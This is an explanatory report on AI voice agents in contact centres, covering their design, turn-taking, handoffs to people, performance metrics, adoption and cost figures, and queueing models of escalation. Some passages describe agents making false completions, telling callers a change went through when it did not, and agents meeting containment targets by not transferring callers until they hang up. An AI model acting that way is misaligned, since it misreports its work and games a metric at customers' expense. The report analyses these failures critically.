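# AI voice agents in contact centres: deployment, reliability and harm to customers

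## What a contact-centre voice agent is and how its work is measured

A contact centre handles an organisation's customer enquiries by phone and through other channels, such as email and chat. For decades, most callers first reached an interactive voice response (IVR) system, an automated menu that responds to key presses or a few recognised phrases. A voice agent is newer software that answers the same phone line and uses AI to converse with callers in ordinary speech. It can also act on the organisation's records, for example to find an order, move an appointment or issue a refund. Contact centres have long called their own staff "agents" too, so "human representative" is a clearer term for an employee who takes calls.

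Voice agents can do more harm than phone menus because they can change records. When a menu sends a caller to the wrong department, the caller loses a few minutes and notices the mistake. A voice agent can enter the wrong information in a record, or fail to update it, while the caller hangs up believing the request was handled.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a customer who has moved house calls a retailer to change the delivery address for a parcel. The voice agent greets the caller and asks what the call is about. To check the caller's identity, it asks for an order number and the old postcode, and the retailer's software compares the answers with the customer's record. The agent then looks up the order through a tool call, which is a request to a company system, and finds that the parcel has not left the warehouse. It asks for the new address, reads it back and waits for a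 yes. Another tool call writes the address into the order, and the order system returns a success or an error. The agent tells the caller the outcome, and the caller hangs up. If the postcode does not match, the parcel is already on a van, or the caller asks for a person, the agent could instead transfer the call to a human representative, which is called an escalation.

The AI model carries the conversation but doesn't do all of this work. OpenAI's developer guide to GPT-Live, the voice model the company released in July 2026, assigns permissions, confirmations and business records to the retailer's own application. That application is ordinary software with fixed rules, and it decides whether the change goes through.

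Much of the guide concerns what goes wrong between the two. Transcripts contain mistakes and unfinished phrases. When callers correct themselves ("fourteen, no, forty"), the application has to discard the request it was already working on. If the caller interrupts, the agent stops talking but the work it started continues, so saying "wait" may not stop the action. A reply from the order system can get lost, and an agent that tries again may repeat the action, which is harmless for an address change but can do harm with a refund. The agent may also announce a change that the order system never confirmed. This error is a false completion, in which the agent tells the caller that something has happened when it has not. OpenAI's sample instructions try to prevent it by allowing the model to say "complete" only after the company's system has reported success.

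### From key presses to free speech

Phone menus are about as old as the touch-tone phone. In 1964, IBM introduced a unit that let people query a mainframe computer from a telephone keypad and hear a spoken answer. Interactive voice response (IVR) spread from the 1980s as storing recorded speech became cheap. Its faults were familiar early on. *Natural Spoken Dialogue Systems For Telephony Applications*, an article from AT&T Labs, notes that callers have to remember which arbitrary number goes with which action, and that the top-level headings are so broad that callers cannot tell which one covers their problem. For example, a customer with a new address might reasonably try "orders", "deliveries" or "my account".

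Speech recognition arrived on phone lines in the early 1990s, at first as a substitute for the keypad. In *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications*, Rabiner describes an AT&T system in Spain, where touch-tone phones were scarce, that let callers say "one" instead of pressing it. Later versions let callers name the service they wanted. A tutorial from the International Engineering Consortium distinguishes this "press or say one" style from directed dialogue, in which the system offers a short choice, such as account information or rate information, and listens for one of the two. Longer inputs were harder to recognise, and in 1997 Rabiner warned against taking credit card numbers by voice until recognisers got fewer than one digit in 200 wrong. Even at that rate, about 8% of 16-digit numbers would contain at least one mistake if errors were independent (1 − 0.995^16).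 Rabiner put the figure at 10% or more.

AT&T's experimental "How May I Help You?" system went further and let callers put the request in their own words. It sorted what they said into 15 kinds of request, and according to the AT&T article it could sort 97% of requests correctly with a word error rate of 32%. (The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken.) It could tolerate so many errors because the requests contained redundant information. A caller who wanted credit for a wrong number might say "I just made a call to a wrong telephone number", and if the recogniser transcribed "wrong" as "long", the words "I just made" still pointed to the right category. A new address has hardly any redundancy, because nothing else in the sentence shows that the house number is 40 and not 14. Agents built on large language models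 don't need a fixed list of categories. They compose their own replies, ask follow-up questions and choose which tool calls to make. But because they carry out requests as well as routing them, they need to be precise about names and numbers in a way the AT&T system did not.

### Three ways to build one

The oldest current design is the cascaded pipeline, which runs three programs in sequence. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model reads the text and writes a reply or a tool call, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. In the plain version, each program waits for the one before it, so delays add up, and errors do too. If the recogniser wrongly writes "14", the language model has no audio to check against and will put 14 in the tool call. It also receives the same text for a doubtful, drawn-out "yes" as for a firm one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026)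 describes the company's early cascaded system as slow and stilted, though OpenAI was launching a replacement at the time. The design has an advantage for a company that handles other people's accounts. As OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* points out, the company can store the text between stages, run policy checks on it, and hold back speech until the reply has passed.

A speech-to-speech model replaces the three programs with one that takes in audio and produces audio. OpenAI's version can also make tool calls. The model responds faster and can detect tone and pacing, but the company loses a convenient chance to check a written reply before the caller hears it, and a misheard digit can go straight into a tool call. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* that audio uses up capacity that a text-only model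 can use for facts, instructions and tools. They cite benchmark results in which voice models complete far fewer customer-service tasks than text models.

The 2026 design is meant to provide both. A fast, full-duplex model, which can listen and speak at the same time, handles the conversation and passes anything difficult to a slower text model in the background. Thinking Machines previewed such a system in May 2026. Its speaking model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound and producing 200 milliseconds of output, according to the company's *Interaction Models*. OpenAI added GPT-Live to ChatGPT in July and opened it to other companies in September, with customer support by phone among the intended uses (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

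Hu and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA give the clearest account of the timing. Their speaking model normally replies about 320 milliseconds after the other person stops. If the request needs a tool, it waits about 640 milliseconds and then says something like "Let me pull that up", which takes about a second. When the phrase ends, the transcript goes to the background model, which makes the tool calls and writes an answer for the speaking model to read out. The training examples allow one more second for this background work, so the caller hears a voice after about two thirds of a second and the answer after about 2.6 seconds. A slow order system would lengthen the wait for the answer. Uberti and Malkani (2026), engineers who built GPT-Live, write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". Quoting only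 the time to the first sound therefore makes a system seem faster than it is, and OpenAI tells developers to time phrases such as "I'm checking" separately from the answer the caller needs.

Splitting the work creates a new way to fail, because the background model can only act on requests the speaking model passes to it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duopra*, examined an existing system of this kind on recordings of people who hesitated and corrected themselves. The speaking model passed on a request in only 11% of sessions, so the system could not have succeeded more often than that, however good its background model. They attribute this to the particular system rather than the design, and retraining the speaking model raised the success rate roughly ninefold. In the NVIDIA system, tested on fluent requests in synthetic speech, the handover signal was missing for 3 to 8% of requests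 that needed a tool. The opposite error, consulting the background model unnecessarily, mostly wastes time. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SALMONN-duo*, trained their speaking model to avoid this error by learning which questions it can answer on its own.

Details can also get lost when the speaking model sends a request to the background model or relays its answer. Thinking Machines sends the background model the whole conversation. Chen and colleagues have the speaking model write a self-contained request, which is shorter but will mislead the background model if it omits the caller's last correction. Hu and colleagues trained their speaking model to repeat the background model's answer word for word, while OpenAI trained GPT-Live to paraphrase it. Paraphrasing probably sounds more natural, but exact repetition seems better for a house number or a delivery date.

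### Knowing when the caller has finished

Cascaded pipelines and most speech-to-speech models take turns with the caller, so the system has to decide when the caller's turn is over. This is difficult because callers also pause before they have finished, for example halfway through reading out an address. The usual method starts with voice activity detection, a small program that labels each moment of sound as speech or not speech. Once silence has lasted for a set time, the system treats the turn as finished and starts its reply. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* lists voice activity detection as the default for OpenAI's speech-to-speech sessions. Developers can adjust the length of silence, according to *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of how people talk with voice agents.

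No fixed silence timeout works well. Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, studied just under two hours of Turkish video calls between six people. They found 578 places where a speaker had finished and 633 where the speaker paused and then went on. The median pause lasted half a second. A system with a fixed timeout would have to wait 1.38 seconds after every finished turn to interrupt no more than one pause in ten, whereas people usually leave gaps of a few hundred milliseconds. These were conversations between people, in one language, and callers to a retailer may pause differently. But Popit, Rungseesiripak and colleagues (2025), in *Thai Semantic End-of-Turn Detection for Real-Time Voice Agents*, also criticise silence detectors for adding hundreds of milliseconds of delay and still failing when speakers hesitate. Background noise can also cause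 errors.

Some newer systems add an end-of-turn model, which estimates from the words so far whether the caller has finished a turn. The system runs this model after a short silence. If the score is high enough, the agent replies at once; otherwise it waits for a longer timeout to run out. Bayrak and colleagues simulated this arrangement and found that their best text model saved only about 0.09 seconds on average at the same rate of interruption. The words can be misleading because people often pause after a complete clause. A caller who says "I've moved to 40 Mill Road" may still be about to give the flat number. Information about timing, such as how long the caller has been speaking, helped to distinguish these pauses from finished turns.

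In GPT-Live and similar full-duplex models, the speaking model itself decides many times a second whether to talk or keep listening, with no separate detector on the live audio. OpenAI reports that Speak, a language-tutoring company, saw almost 80% fewer interruptions after switching to GPT-Live, but does not describe how Speak counted them. The NVIDIA system did much worse, breaking in on about half of a set of recordings with natural hesitations, typically with a short remark such as "Okay, I am here." Because the speaking model keeps listening while it talks, the background model usually still received the whole request. Such a remark may irritate a caller, but it does less damage than a turn-based agent treating half an address as the whole address.

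### Handing the call to a person

In a cold transfer, the agent passes the call to a human representative and sends nothing else, so the caller has to give the order number and postcode and explain the problem again. In a transfer with a summary, the representative also sees a note of the conversation on screen, often beside the customer's record. This spares the caller the repetition, but the note also passes on the agent's mistakes. A busy representative who reads "identity confirmed, new address 14 Mill Road" has little reason to ask the caller for the address again, which would have revealed that the house number was 40.

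With a call-back, the agent ends the call and promises that someone will ring later. The caller does not have to wait on hold, but depends on the company to ring at a time when they can answer. Call-backs can also distort the statistics, because the original call ends without a human representative and, unless the company links it to the later one, looks like a call that the agent dealt with alone.

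### The usual measures

Contact centres judge voice agents mostly by figures that they already kept for menus and staff.

| Measure | Definition | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Share of calls that end without reaching a human representative | The phone system, automatically; the agent's vendor often reports it |
| Escalation rate | Share of calls that the agent transfers to a human representative | The phone system, automatically |
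| Handling time | Average length of a call; for staff, usually including hold time and the paperwork afterwards | The phone system, automatically |
| Customer satisfaction score | Average rating, or share of good ratings, in a short survey after the call | The company or a survey firm, from callers who reply |
| Repeat-call rate | Share of callers who ring again about the same matter within a set number of days | The company, by matching phone numbers or accounts |
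| Resolution rate | Share of calls that solve the caller's problem | The company or vendor, from transcripts, records or a question to the caller |

Containment is the easiest of these measures to collect and the easiest to misread. It counts callers who get their address changed, but also those who hang up in frustration. A low escalation rate is similarly ambiguous, because the agent may be capable or may be ignoring requests for a person. The rate also doesn't show whether transferred callers reached the right department, or gave up in the queue before reaching anyone.

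Short calls lower the average handling time, even when the caller gave up after twenty seconds. If a company counts only the representative's part of a transferred call, the figure leaves out the minutes the caller first spent with the voice agent. The average for staff can also rise without their work getting worse, because the voice agent takes the simple calls and leaves them the difficult ones.

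The satisfaction score comes from callers, but only from those who stay for the survey, which people who hang up in anger are unlikely to do. A caller surveyed straight after a false completion believes that the parcel is going to the new house and may well give full marks. The repeat-call rate can reveal this error later, when the parcel turns up at the old address, but only if the caller rings back within the chosen number of days and from a number or account that the company can match. It misses callers who email instead or drive over to fetch the parcel.

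The resolution rate comes closest to measuring what the caller cares about, but its value depends on how the company determines that a call was resolved. A reviewer or AI model grading the transcript of a false completion will probably mark the call as solved, because the transcript contains a clear request, a polite confirmation and a thank-you. A caller asked that same afternoon will probably also say the problem was solved. OpenAI advises testing a booking assistant by listening to the confirmation and then checking that the correct appointment is in the system. For the retailer, that means opening the order after the call and checking the address.

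## How widely voice agents are used: company figures and industry surveys

Nobody publishes a count of the calls that voice agents answer. Evidence of how widely they are used comes from vendors' announcements, surveys of managers and statistics that websites copy from one another. The better surveys suggest that by late 2026 contact centres were spending heavily on AI and many had at least considered voice agents, but that people probably still answered most calls.

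### Pilots and live systems

The clearest survey is two years old. Gartner (2024), a research firm that advises companies on technology, asked 187 customer service managers in July and August 2024 about customer-facing "GenAI voicebots", its name for voice agents built on generative AI. Five per cent had deployed one, 11% were piloting one and 44% were exploring the idea. Few surveys separate phone from chat, and pilots from live systems, in this way. In its headline, Gartner made neither distinction and reported that 85% of managers would "explore or pilot" some kind of conversational AI, including chat, in 2025.

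Gartner's 5% figure represents about nine of 187 organisations. Gartner published only a summary of its questions, and a manager could presumably answer "deployed" even if the voice agent handled only one minor phone line. The share of calls that voice agents took in 2024 may therefore have been well below 5%. Gartner's later announcements focus on spending, staffing and returns.

Managers' opinion of the technology has since improved. In 2025 they ranked AI agents outside the ten most valuable technologies, both for that year and for two years ahead, according to Gartner (2025). Some complained of "agent-washing", in which vendors sell rule-based software as agents. This is also a problem for surveys, because a manager whose vendor has relabelled an old phone menu may report having a voice agent. In April and May 2026, Gartner (2026) asked 199 managers which channels would be most valuable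 in two years, and voicebots came third, behind AI chatbots and live chat. The same managers reported that AI spending had risen by 38% while their overall budgets had grown by 2%, though the AI spending also covers chatbots and software that assists staff.

Vendors' revenue is not a much better guide to how widely voice agents are used. Walker (2026), in *Why Voice AI Adoption Is Accelerating in 2026*, reports that the telecoms supplier AudioCodes expanded its conversational AI business by more than 50% in a year, and that its AI and managed services together had reached $80 million in annual recurring revenue. Neither figure can be converted into a number of calls. Zendesk, which makes customer-support software, announced in July 2026 that its voice product had passed 100 "opportunities", which normally means prospective sales, in its first year. The announcement also mentions a deployment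 of 4,000 seats, but seats are usually licences for human staff.

Estimates of the size of the whole market differ so widely that they are hard to use. Walker quotes a forecast of $2.4 billion in 2024, growing by 34.8% a year, which implies about $3.2 billion in 2025. In the same sentence, Walker gives $14.79 billion for 2025. Coval's *Voice AI 2026* puts the market at $10.3 billion. The figures are probably based on different definitions of the market.

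Phone calls are still a large part of contact centres' work, so voice agents have plenty they could take over. ContactBabel's *Voice AI* puts voice at around 70% of inbound contacts in UK and US contact centres. The figure is 62% in *Voice AI in the Contact Centre* and 40% in Zendesk's research, perhaps because the firms surveyed different kinds of company. In the UK, the share of live calls has fallen only slowly, from 67.8% of inbound contacts to 63.4% over about ten years, according to *Contact Centre Leaders say the same thing*, even though managers have kept predicting a drop.

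ContactBabel, a research firm that surveys contact centres, also reports that automation handles only a small minority of calls from start to finish. *The Great Contact Center Standoff*, published in Contact Center Pipeline, concludes from ContactBabel's 2025 survey of 192 US organisations that the move to digital channels and automation "seems to have stalled". Barbara Dondiego, chief executive of the telephony company AVOXI, put most organisations' use of AI at 5–10% of real-world deployments in an April 2026 interview for *How Cloud Voice AI Is Reviving the Contact Center in 2026* (Willing, 2026). It is unclear what this is a percentage of, but a vendor has little reason to understate demand.

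### Where the 19% figure comes from

According to one widely copied and much higher statistic, voice AI handled 19% of inbound contact-centre volume in 2026, up from 6% in 2024. VoxBooster's *Customer Service AI Statistics 2026* repeats it and cites a single source, Digital Applied's *Customer Service AI Agent Statistics 2026* (2026).

Digital Applied, an agency that sells help with AI projects, attributes the figure to "Forrester Wave research" but gives no report title, date or link, so the figure cannot be traced to its origin. Forrester is a research firm, and its Wave reports compare vendors' products, so they would be an unlikely source for worldwide call volumes.

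There is also reason to doubt Digital Applied's figures, because it uses 19% for three different quantities: the share of inbound volume that voice AI handles, the share of AI-handled contacts that arrive by voice, and the share of companies that have replaced their main phone menu with an AI agent. If the first two are both right, voice AI handles 19 of every 100 inbound contacts, and those 19 are 19% of all the contacts AI handles, so AI must handle all 100. That is hard to reconcile with Digital Applied's statement that only 27% of companies have AI in full production on even one channel.

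Other parts of the list have similar faults. Digital Applied published it in April 2026 but describes pilots already running "in late 2026". The company also defines a resolved contact as one where the customer does not come back within 72 hours, then reports that customers came back within that time after 11.3% of the contacts AI resolved.

The UK phone figures are also hard to reconcile with 19%. If voice agents had taken 19 points of inbound volume from staff, live calls would have fallen from about 63% of contacts at the end of 2025 to about 44%. The two could be compatible if voice agents had mostly replaced phone menus, or if the UK lagged far behind other countries, but neither explanation would correct the arithmetic in the original list.

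According to the same list, 64% of large companies' support teams ran a pilot in 2026 and 27% had a live system. These figures would update the 2024 survey, but Digital Applied attributes them to "Gartner CX research", again without a title or link, and they cover all channels, not only the phone.

### What vendors claim about performance

Levin (2026), the founder of the voice-agent company Regal, writes in the trade magazine *Contact Center Pipeline* that voice agents have a containment rate above 97%, compared with 20–40% for older automated systems. The evidence is Regal's own ("Internally, we find"). Levin adds that the company has handled more than 350 million calls, with a customer satisfaction score above 85%.

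Levin does not give the denominator of the 97%, which can greatly change the result. For example, if 1,000 people call, 400 ask for a person during the greeting, and the agent transfers 18 of the remaining 600, containment is 97% when the company leaves out the 400 and 58% when it counts everyone who called.

Transfer rates also depend on the kind of call. A voice agent that only gives out opening hours will transfer fewer callers than one that deals with disputed bills, and Levin does not say whether the older systems handled the same kinds of calls. Levin also does not separate inbound calls from those the agents placed. An outbound appointment reminder will usually end without a human representative, however good or bad the software is.

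Gartner (2022) estimated that about 17 million human representatives worked in contact centres worldwide. Regal's 350 million calls come to about 21 for each of them, perhaps a day's work. That total covers only one vendor, but it built up over an unstated period.

Coval, which sells tools for testing voice agents, reports success rates of 95% in controlled demonstrations and 62% in the first week with real customers. A believable explanation is that demonstrations take place in quiet rooms with clear speakers who follow the script, while customers call from cars, interrupt and change their minds. But Coval does not define success, and it describes its sample only as interviews and "thousands of production voice agents". It also stands to profit from concern about the gap, and promises 90% success within three months to companies that test systematically.

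In the same document, Coval describes voice agents reaching resolution rates of 75–85%, but also says that many deployments with millions of conversations a month have little or no means of evaluating them. If so, it is hard to see how their operators would know the resolution rate.

Claims about named customers are more concrete, but not necessarily more reliable. Walker reports that Granite Credit Union, a US financial cooperative, reached 60% containment and saved 1,400 hours of manual work in four months, roughly the work of two full-time employees. Walker also reports that another credit union, Service 1st, cut the contacts its staff handled by 29% and its average waiting time by 71%, while the share of callers who gave up waiting fell from 25% to 1%. Walker gives no call volumes and no comparison with similar credit unions that kept their old systems. The fall in abandoned calls may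 also partly reflect how they are counted. When software answers every call immediately, hardly anyone has to queue, and callers who hang up on the voice agent may not be counted as having given up.

Microsoft's *‘Hold times are for the old times’* promotes PolyAI, a British voice-agent company, and names Metro Bank, Whitbread, Pacific Gas & Electric and UniCredit among its customers. It gives no figures for containment or satisfaction, saying only that the agents handle "many of the calls they receive" without human help and that satisfaction scores are climbing in internal tests.

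| Claim | Reported by | Denominator | Calls included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment above 97% | Levin, for Regal | Not given | Not given; may include outbound |
| Satisfaction above 85% | Levin, for Regal | Not given; 350 million calls in total, but no number of survey replies | Not given; may include outbound |
| Resolution of 75–85% | Coval | Not given | Not given |
| Success of 62% in the first week | Coval | Not given | Calls from real customers, types not given |
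| Containment of 60% | Walker, on Granite | Not given | Not given |
| 29% fewer contacts for staff | Walker, on Service 1st | Monthly contacts that staff handled before the change | All contacts, possibly including chat |

None of these sources mentions a check by anyone outside the companies concerned. The numbers could still be accurate, and Regal may well have a product line on which 97% of calls never reach a person. But a manager could not use that figure to predict what would happen on another company's phone line.

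### Cost per call and return on the money

ContactBabel puts the cost of a voice AI interaction at about 40 cents, 94% less than the $7.16 for a live call. Digital Applied puts the cost per resolved call at $1.18 for voice AI and $11.40 for a live agent, figures it attributes to McKinsey, again without a link.

The 94% saving applies only to calls that the voice agent finishes. At Granite's containment rate of 60%, every call would cost 40 cents and four in ten would then cost another $7.16. The average would be $3.26 per call, a saving of 54%. That still overstates the saving, because it assumes that nobody hangs up with the problem unsolved and calls again. The $7.16 is also an average over all live calls, including long and difficult ones, so the simple calls that voice agents tend to take would cost less than that with a person.

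Today's prices may not last. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved problem, which is more than many companies pay for offshore human representatives. It expects data-centre costs to rise, AI vendors to stop subsidising prices, and more complicated tasks to need more computing. The forecast covers chat as well as voice.

Managers' reports of their returns are less favourable than the vendors' figures. In a survey run between January and April 2026, only 24% of customer service leaders could show a positive financial return across their uses of AI, although they had allocated a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets to it (Gartner, 2026). The survey covered 1,303 leaders from ten business functions, and Gartner does not say how many ran customer service. In a separate survey of 275 service leaders in July and August 2026, only 4% had achieved the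 return they expected (Gibson, 2026, *AI ROI falls short for customer service*).

Both results can be true, because a project can make money and still fall short of what a sales presentation led a manager to expect. Both surveys cover all kinds of AI, so voice agents could be doing better or worse than the average.

### The $80 billion forecast

In August 2022, Gartner forecast that conversational AI would reduce the labour costs of contact centres by $80 billion in 2026. It expected AI to automate one interaction in ten by then, up from an estimated 1.6%. The forecast covered chat as well as voice, and included interactions that were only partly automated. Gartner estimated that partial automation, such as collecting a caller's name, policy number and reason for calling, could save up to a third of the time a representative would normally spend on the interaction.

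CallSphere's *Contact Center AI*, a vendor's blog post, dates the forecast to January 2026 and calls it "a measurement of savings already accumulating". Walker, writing in June 2026, correctly treats it as a forecast but considers it "secondary" whether the number turns out to be correct.

The $80 billion saving looked large even in 2022. If it all came from fully automating one interaction in ten, the total wage bill would be about $800 billion, or $47,000 for each of the 17 million representatives. That is a high average for a workforce that includes many people in low-wage countries, so partial automation would have to supply much of the saving.

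No survey has measured the saving in dollars, but staffing figures allow a rough check of the $80 billion figure. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of the 275 leaders Gartner surveyed in summer 2026 had reduced the number of human representatives because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over the previous 18 months. If the other 79% made no such cuts, the average reduction across all the organisations is about 3.5%. Of 17 million representatives, that would be roughly 600,000 jobs, and cutting each one would have to save about $134,000 a year for the total to reach $80 billion.

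This calculation is crude. It gives small and large contact centres equal weight and leaves out cuts made before 2025. More importantly, it leaves out people companies would otherwise have hired. Avoided hiring could be a large part of the saving, but it would have to be enormous to make the forecast right. The other half of the prediction, that one interaction in ten would be automated, may well have come true, since chat and partly automated calls count towards it.

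Later forecasts attributed to Gartner differ. Walker attributes to Gartner a prediction that conversational AI will automate about 70% of support interactions by the end of 2027, seven times the level Gartner had expected for 2026. VoxBooster cites a Gartner forecast from March 2025 that AI will resolve 80% of common problems on its own by 2029 and cut operating costs by 30%. Gartner (2026), however, expects more than half of customer service organisations to double their technology spending by 2028 without an equivalent reduction in staff.

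### Have companies cut support staff?

Most managers say their organisations have not cut staff because of AI so far. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) found that 20% of 321 service leaders had reduced staffing because of AI, while 55% reported stable staffing while handling more customers. The 21% from summer 2026 is nearly the same. With samples of this size, each figure would have a margin of error of four or five percentage points even if the managers had been selected at random, which Gartner does not claim. The 16.7% average cut is based on about 58 organisations.

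In the October 2025 survey, 91% of leaders said senior executives were pushing them to implement AI (Gartner, 2026). Gartner (2026) later reported that 31% had made or planned layoffs in response to AI up to early 2027, and that 63% were gradually shrinking their frontline staff by not replacing people who left. The 63% is hard to reconcile with the 20% who had cut staff because of AI. Some managers may have been describing plans, and others may not have counted an unfilled vacancy as a cut or attributed it to AI. Reported staff cuts seem to depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

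Unfilled vacancies can shrink a contact centre quickly. Michael Chen, an executive at PolyAI, told Microsoft that staff turnover in the industry can exceed 30% a year. At 30%, a contact centre that stopped hiring would lose about 41% of its staff in 18 months without laying anyone off, far more than the average cut of 16.7%. Gibson reports that by summer 2026, 45% of leaders had a hiring freeze, 39% were moving representatives into other parts of the business, and 20% were using forced reductions. Emily Potosky, a Gartner analyst, expects the indirect methods to take time to show results. A survey in 2027 could therefore produce quite different results even if the technology did not change.

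Some organisations have restored posts after an AI roll-out fell short. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. In the summer survey, 7% of all leaders had rehired after earlier reductions and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. At most, then, a third of the 21% who cut staff because of AI had already rehired. The share may be lower, because Gibson does not say that all those who rehired were in that group, and their earlier reductions may have had other causes.

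## When to pass a caller to a person: queueing models and laboratory experiments

The number of human representatives a company still needs depends on which calls its voice agent passes on, and how soon. Operations researchers studied this decision long before voice agents existed, because triage nurses and first-line support staff face it too. Their models show which quantities matter and how a badly chosen target distorts the decision, but they cannot show how well a particular agent works.

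### The gatekeeper model

Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, analysed services in which a "gatekeeper" makes an initial diagnosis of each customer's problem, then either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The harder the problem, the less likely the gatekeeper is to solve it. Shumsky and Pinker used the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and by the specialist to work out what share of customers the firm should want the gatekeeper to refer.

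With a voice agent, the software is the gatekeeper and the human representative is the specialist. A simplified version of the condition for referring needs four quantities: the chance p that the agent solves the problem, the cost a of letting it try, the cost K of having a person handle the call, and the extra cost f of a failed attempt, such as the caller's wasted time or a longer conversation with someone who is now annoyed. Transferring the caller at once costs K. Trying first costs a, and if the attempt fails, a further K + f. The expected cost of trying is therefore a + (1 − p)(K + f), and an immediate transfer is cheaper whenever

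p < (a + f) / (K + f).

ContactBabel puts the cost of an AI interaction at 40 cents and a live call at $7.16. With those figures, if a failed attempt has no extra cost (f = 0), the agent should try any call that it has more than a 6% chance of solving. The threshold rises to 44% if f is $5 and to 75% if f is $20. A company that doesn't count the caller's time and trouble in f will have its agent attempt almost every call.

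Employees are a different case because they cannot help the next customer while they are busy with the current one. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) compares what an employee earns per unit of time by transferring a customer and by carrying on. In the two-attempt version, the first attempt takes time τ1 and works with probability p1, while the second takes time τ2 and always works. The employee earns r for each solved request and loses c for each transfer. If customers are always waiting, an employee who transfers after a failed first attempt earns (p1·r − (1 − p1)·c) / τ1 per unit of time, and one who carries on earns r / (τ1 + (1 − p1)·τ2). The employee should choose the option with the higher rate.

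Suppose a solved request earns 100 points, the first attempt takes 10 minutes and works half the time, the second always works, and a transfer loses no points. Transferring every caller whose first attempt fails earns an average of 5 points a minute. Making a second attempt instead earns 4 points a minute if that attempt takes 30 minutes, but 5.7 if it takes 15. The two choices are equal at 20 minutes. When no other callers are waiting, a transfer only gives the employee idle time, so employees should transfer callers less often.

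A voice agent can answer many calls at once, so a long call doesn't keep other customers waiting. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, extended the model to AI chatbots and found that this removes the main reason to stop early. The bot's time costs almost nothing, so it makes every attempt its developers have programmed before it transfers anyone. The customer's time matters in their model only because customers know the bot's success rate and the likely waits, and choose another channel or go elsewhere if these are poor. A caller whose bank has a single phone number has less choice, so this pressure on the company is probably weaker in practice.

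The model also assumes that a bot can only make cold transfers, but current voice agents can brief the person taking over. Employees who brief a specialist before handing over have less time for the next customer, so in the model, a cold transfer is often better during busy periods. This reason does not apply to software that can take the next call anyway. The model therefore implies that a voice agent that can pass on an accurate summary should always do so, since the summary saves the representative time.

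Adding a bot can also improve the service that employees give. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the best arrangement without a bot is three employees who transfer every customer they fail to help at the first attempt, for a profit of 1.70 per period. Adding a bot that solves about 29% of requests, with no other change, raises the profit to 2.40. The best arrangement with the bot is two employees who handle every case to the end, for a profit of 2.82. The parameters are illustrative, but it is plausible that a bot could take away enough work for employees to keep working on a case instead of transferring the customer.

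### A staffing example

The following invented example shows why an agent that contains 70% of calls doesn't remove 70% of the work.

A contact centre receives 100,000 calls averaging six minutes. This is enough work to keep 100 people busy without pause, so its 110 representatives have a small reserve for busy moments. The company installs a voice agent that handles 70,000 of the calls without passing them to a person, and cuts the staff by 70%, to 33.

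The agent resolves only 56,000 of those 70,000 calls. Half of the 14,000 callers with unresolved problems call again and reach a person. Representatives therefore take the 30,000 calls that the agent did not contain plus 7,000 repeat calls, or 37,000 in total. These calls average nine minutes because the agent has handled the easy ones.

| | Before | What managers expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
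| Calls reaching staff | 100,000 | 30,000 | 37,000 |
| Minutes per call | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Total minutes of work | 600,000 | 180,000 | 333,000 |
| Load, in people working without pause | 100 | 30 | 55.5 |
| Representatives | 110 | 33 | 33 |

The workload has fallen by 44.5%, which is 25.5 points short of 70%. Longer calls account for 15 of those points and repeat calls for the other 10.5. Originally, 1,000 calls arrived every hour. Now 370 an hour reach the representatives, who can answer 220, so the queue grows by 150 callers an hour. Even if none of the 14,000 called again, the load would be 45, still more than 33 people can handle.

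Mathematically, such a queue grows without limit. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, applies this standard result to escalation and concludes that a company cannot set its escalation rule separately from its staffing. Real callers eventually hang up, which keeps the queue finite but leaves their problems unsolved and may cause more repeat calls. Failing to match staffing to escalations is one possible reason the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed job cuts it had linked to a voice agent.

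The company in the example could have cut some jobs safely. A contact centre needs spare staff because calls arrive irregularly, and this reserve shrinks more slowly than the load, roughly with the load's square root. The company had ten people in reserve for a load of 100, so it would need seven or eight for a load of 55.5. Cutting the number of representatives by 43%, from 110 to about 63, would keep the chance of having to queue roughly the same.

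Escalation can also become useless long before the queue becomes unstable. If a caller wants to redirect a parcel that leaves in ten minutes, a person who answers in twenty cannot help. *SARC* covers a related case, in which an agent needs a person's approval before acting. If nobody can respond while the action is still reversible, the system must treat the request as refused. This prevents an unauthorised change, but a caller with a legitimate request still goes without help.

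### What a containment target rewards

Containment includes callers who hang up without being helped, so an agent can meet a containment target by not transferring them. Suppose an agent can solve 30 of 100 calls. If it transfers the other 70, its containment rate is 30%. If it keeps offering suggestions until 40 of those 70 hang up, the rate rises to 70%, although the agent has solved no more problems. The target therefore removes the cost of failure from the company's condition for referring a caller and adds a penalty for every transfer.

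The consultancy McKinsey describes the same effect in *When AI voice agents struggle*, but gives no figures. It says that agents judged on deflection (keeping calls away from staff) or cost per contact persist with calls they should transfer, which leads to more repeat calls and lower satisfaction. Studies of human gatekeepers provide better evidence that transfer targets change behaviour.

Hathaway and colleagues obtained data from a US bank's call centre, where representatives' transfer rates for online-banking access problems ranged from 3.8% to 36.9%. In April 2018 the bank introduced a scorecard, tied to bonuses and shifts, that discouraged transfers of problems that were quick to solve and encouraged fast transfers of long ones. The median transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before to 8.9% in the six months after. There was no comparison group, and other parts of the scorecard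 changed at the same time, so the fall could have more than one cause.

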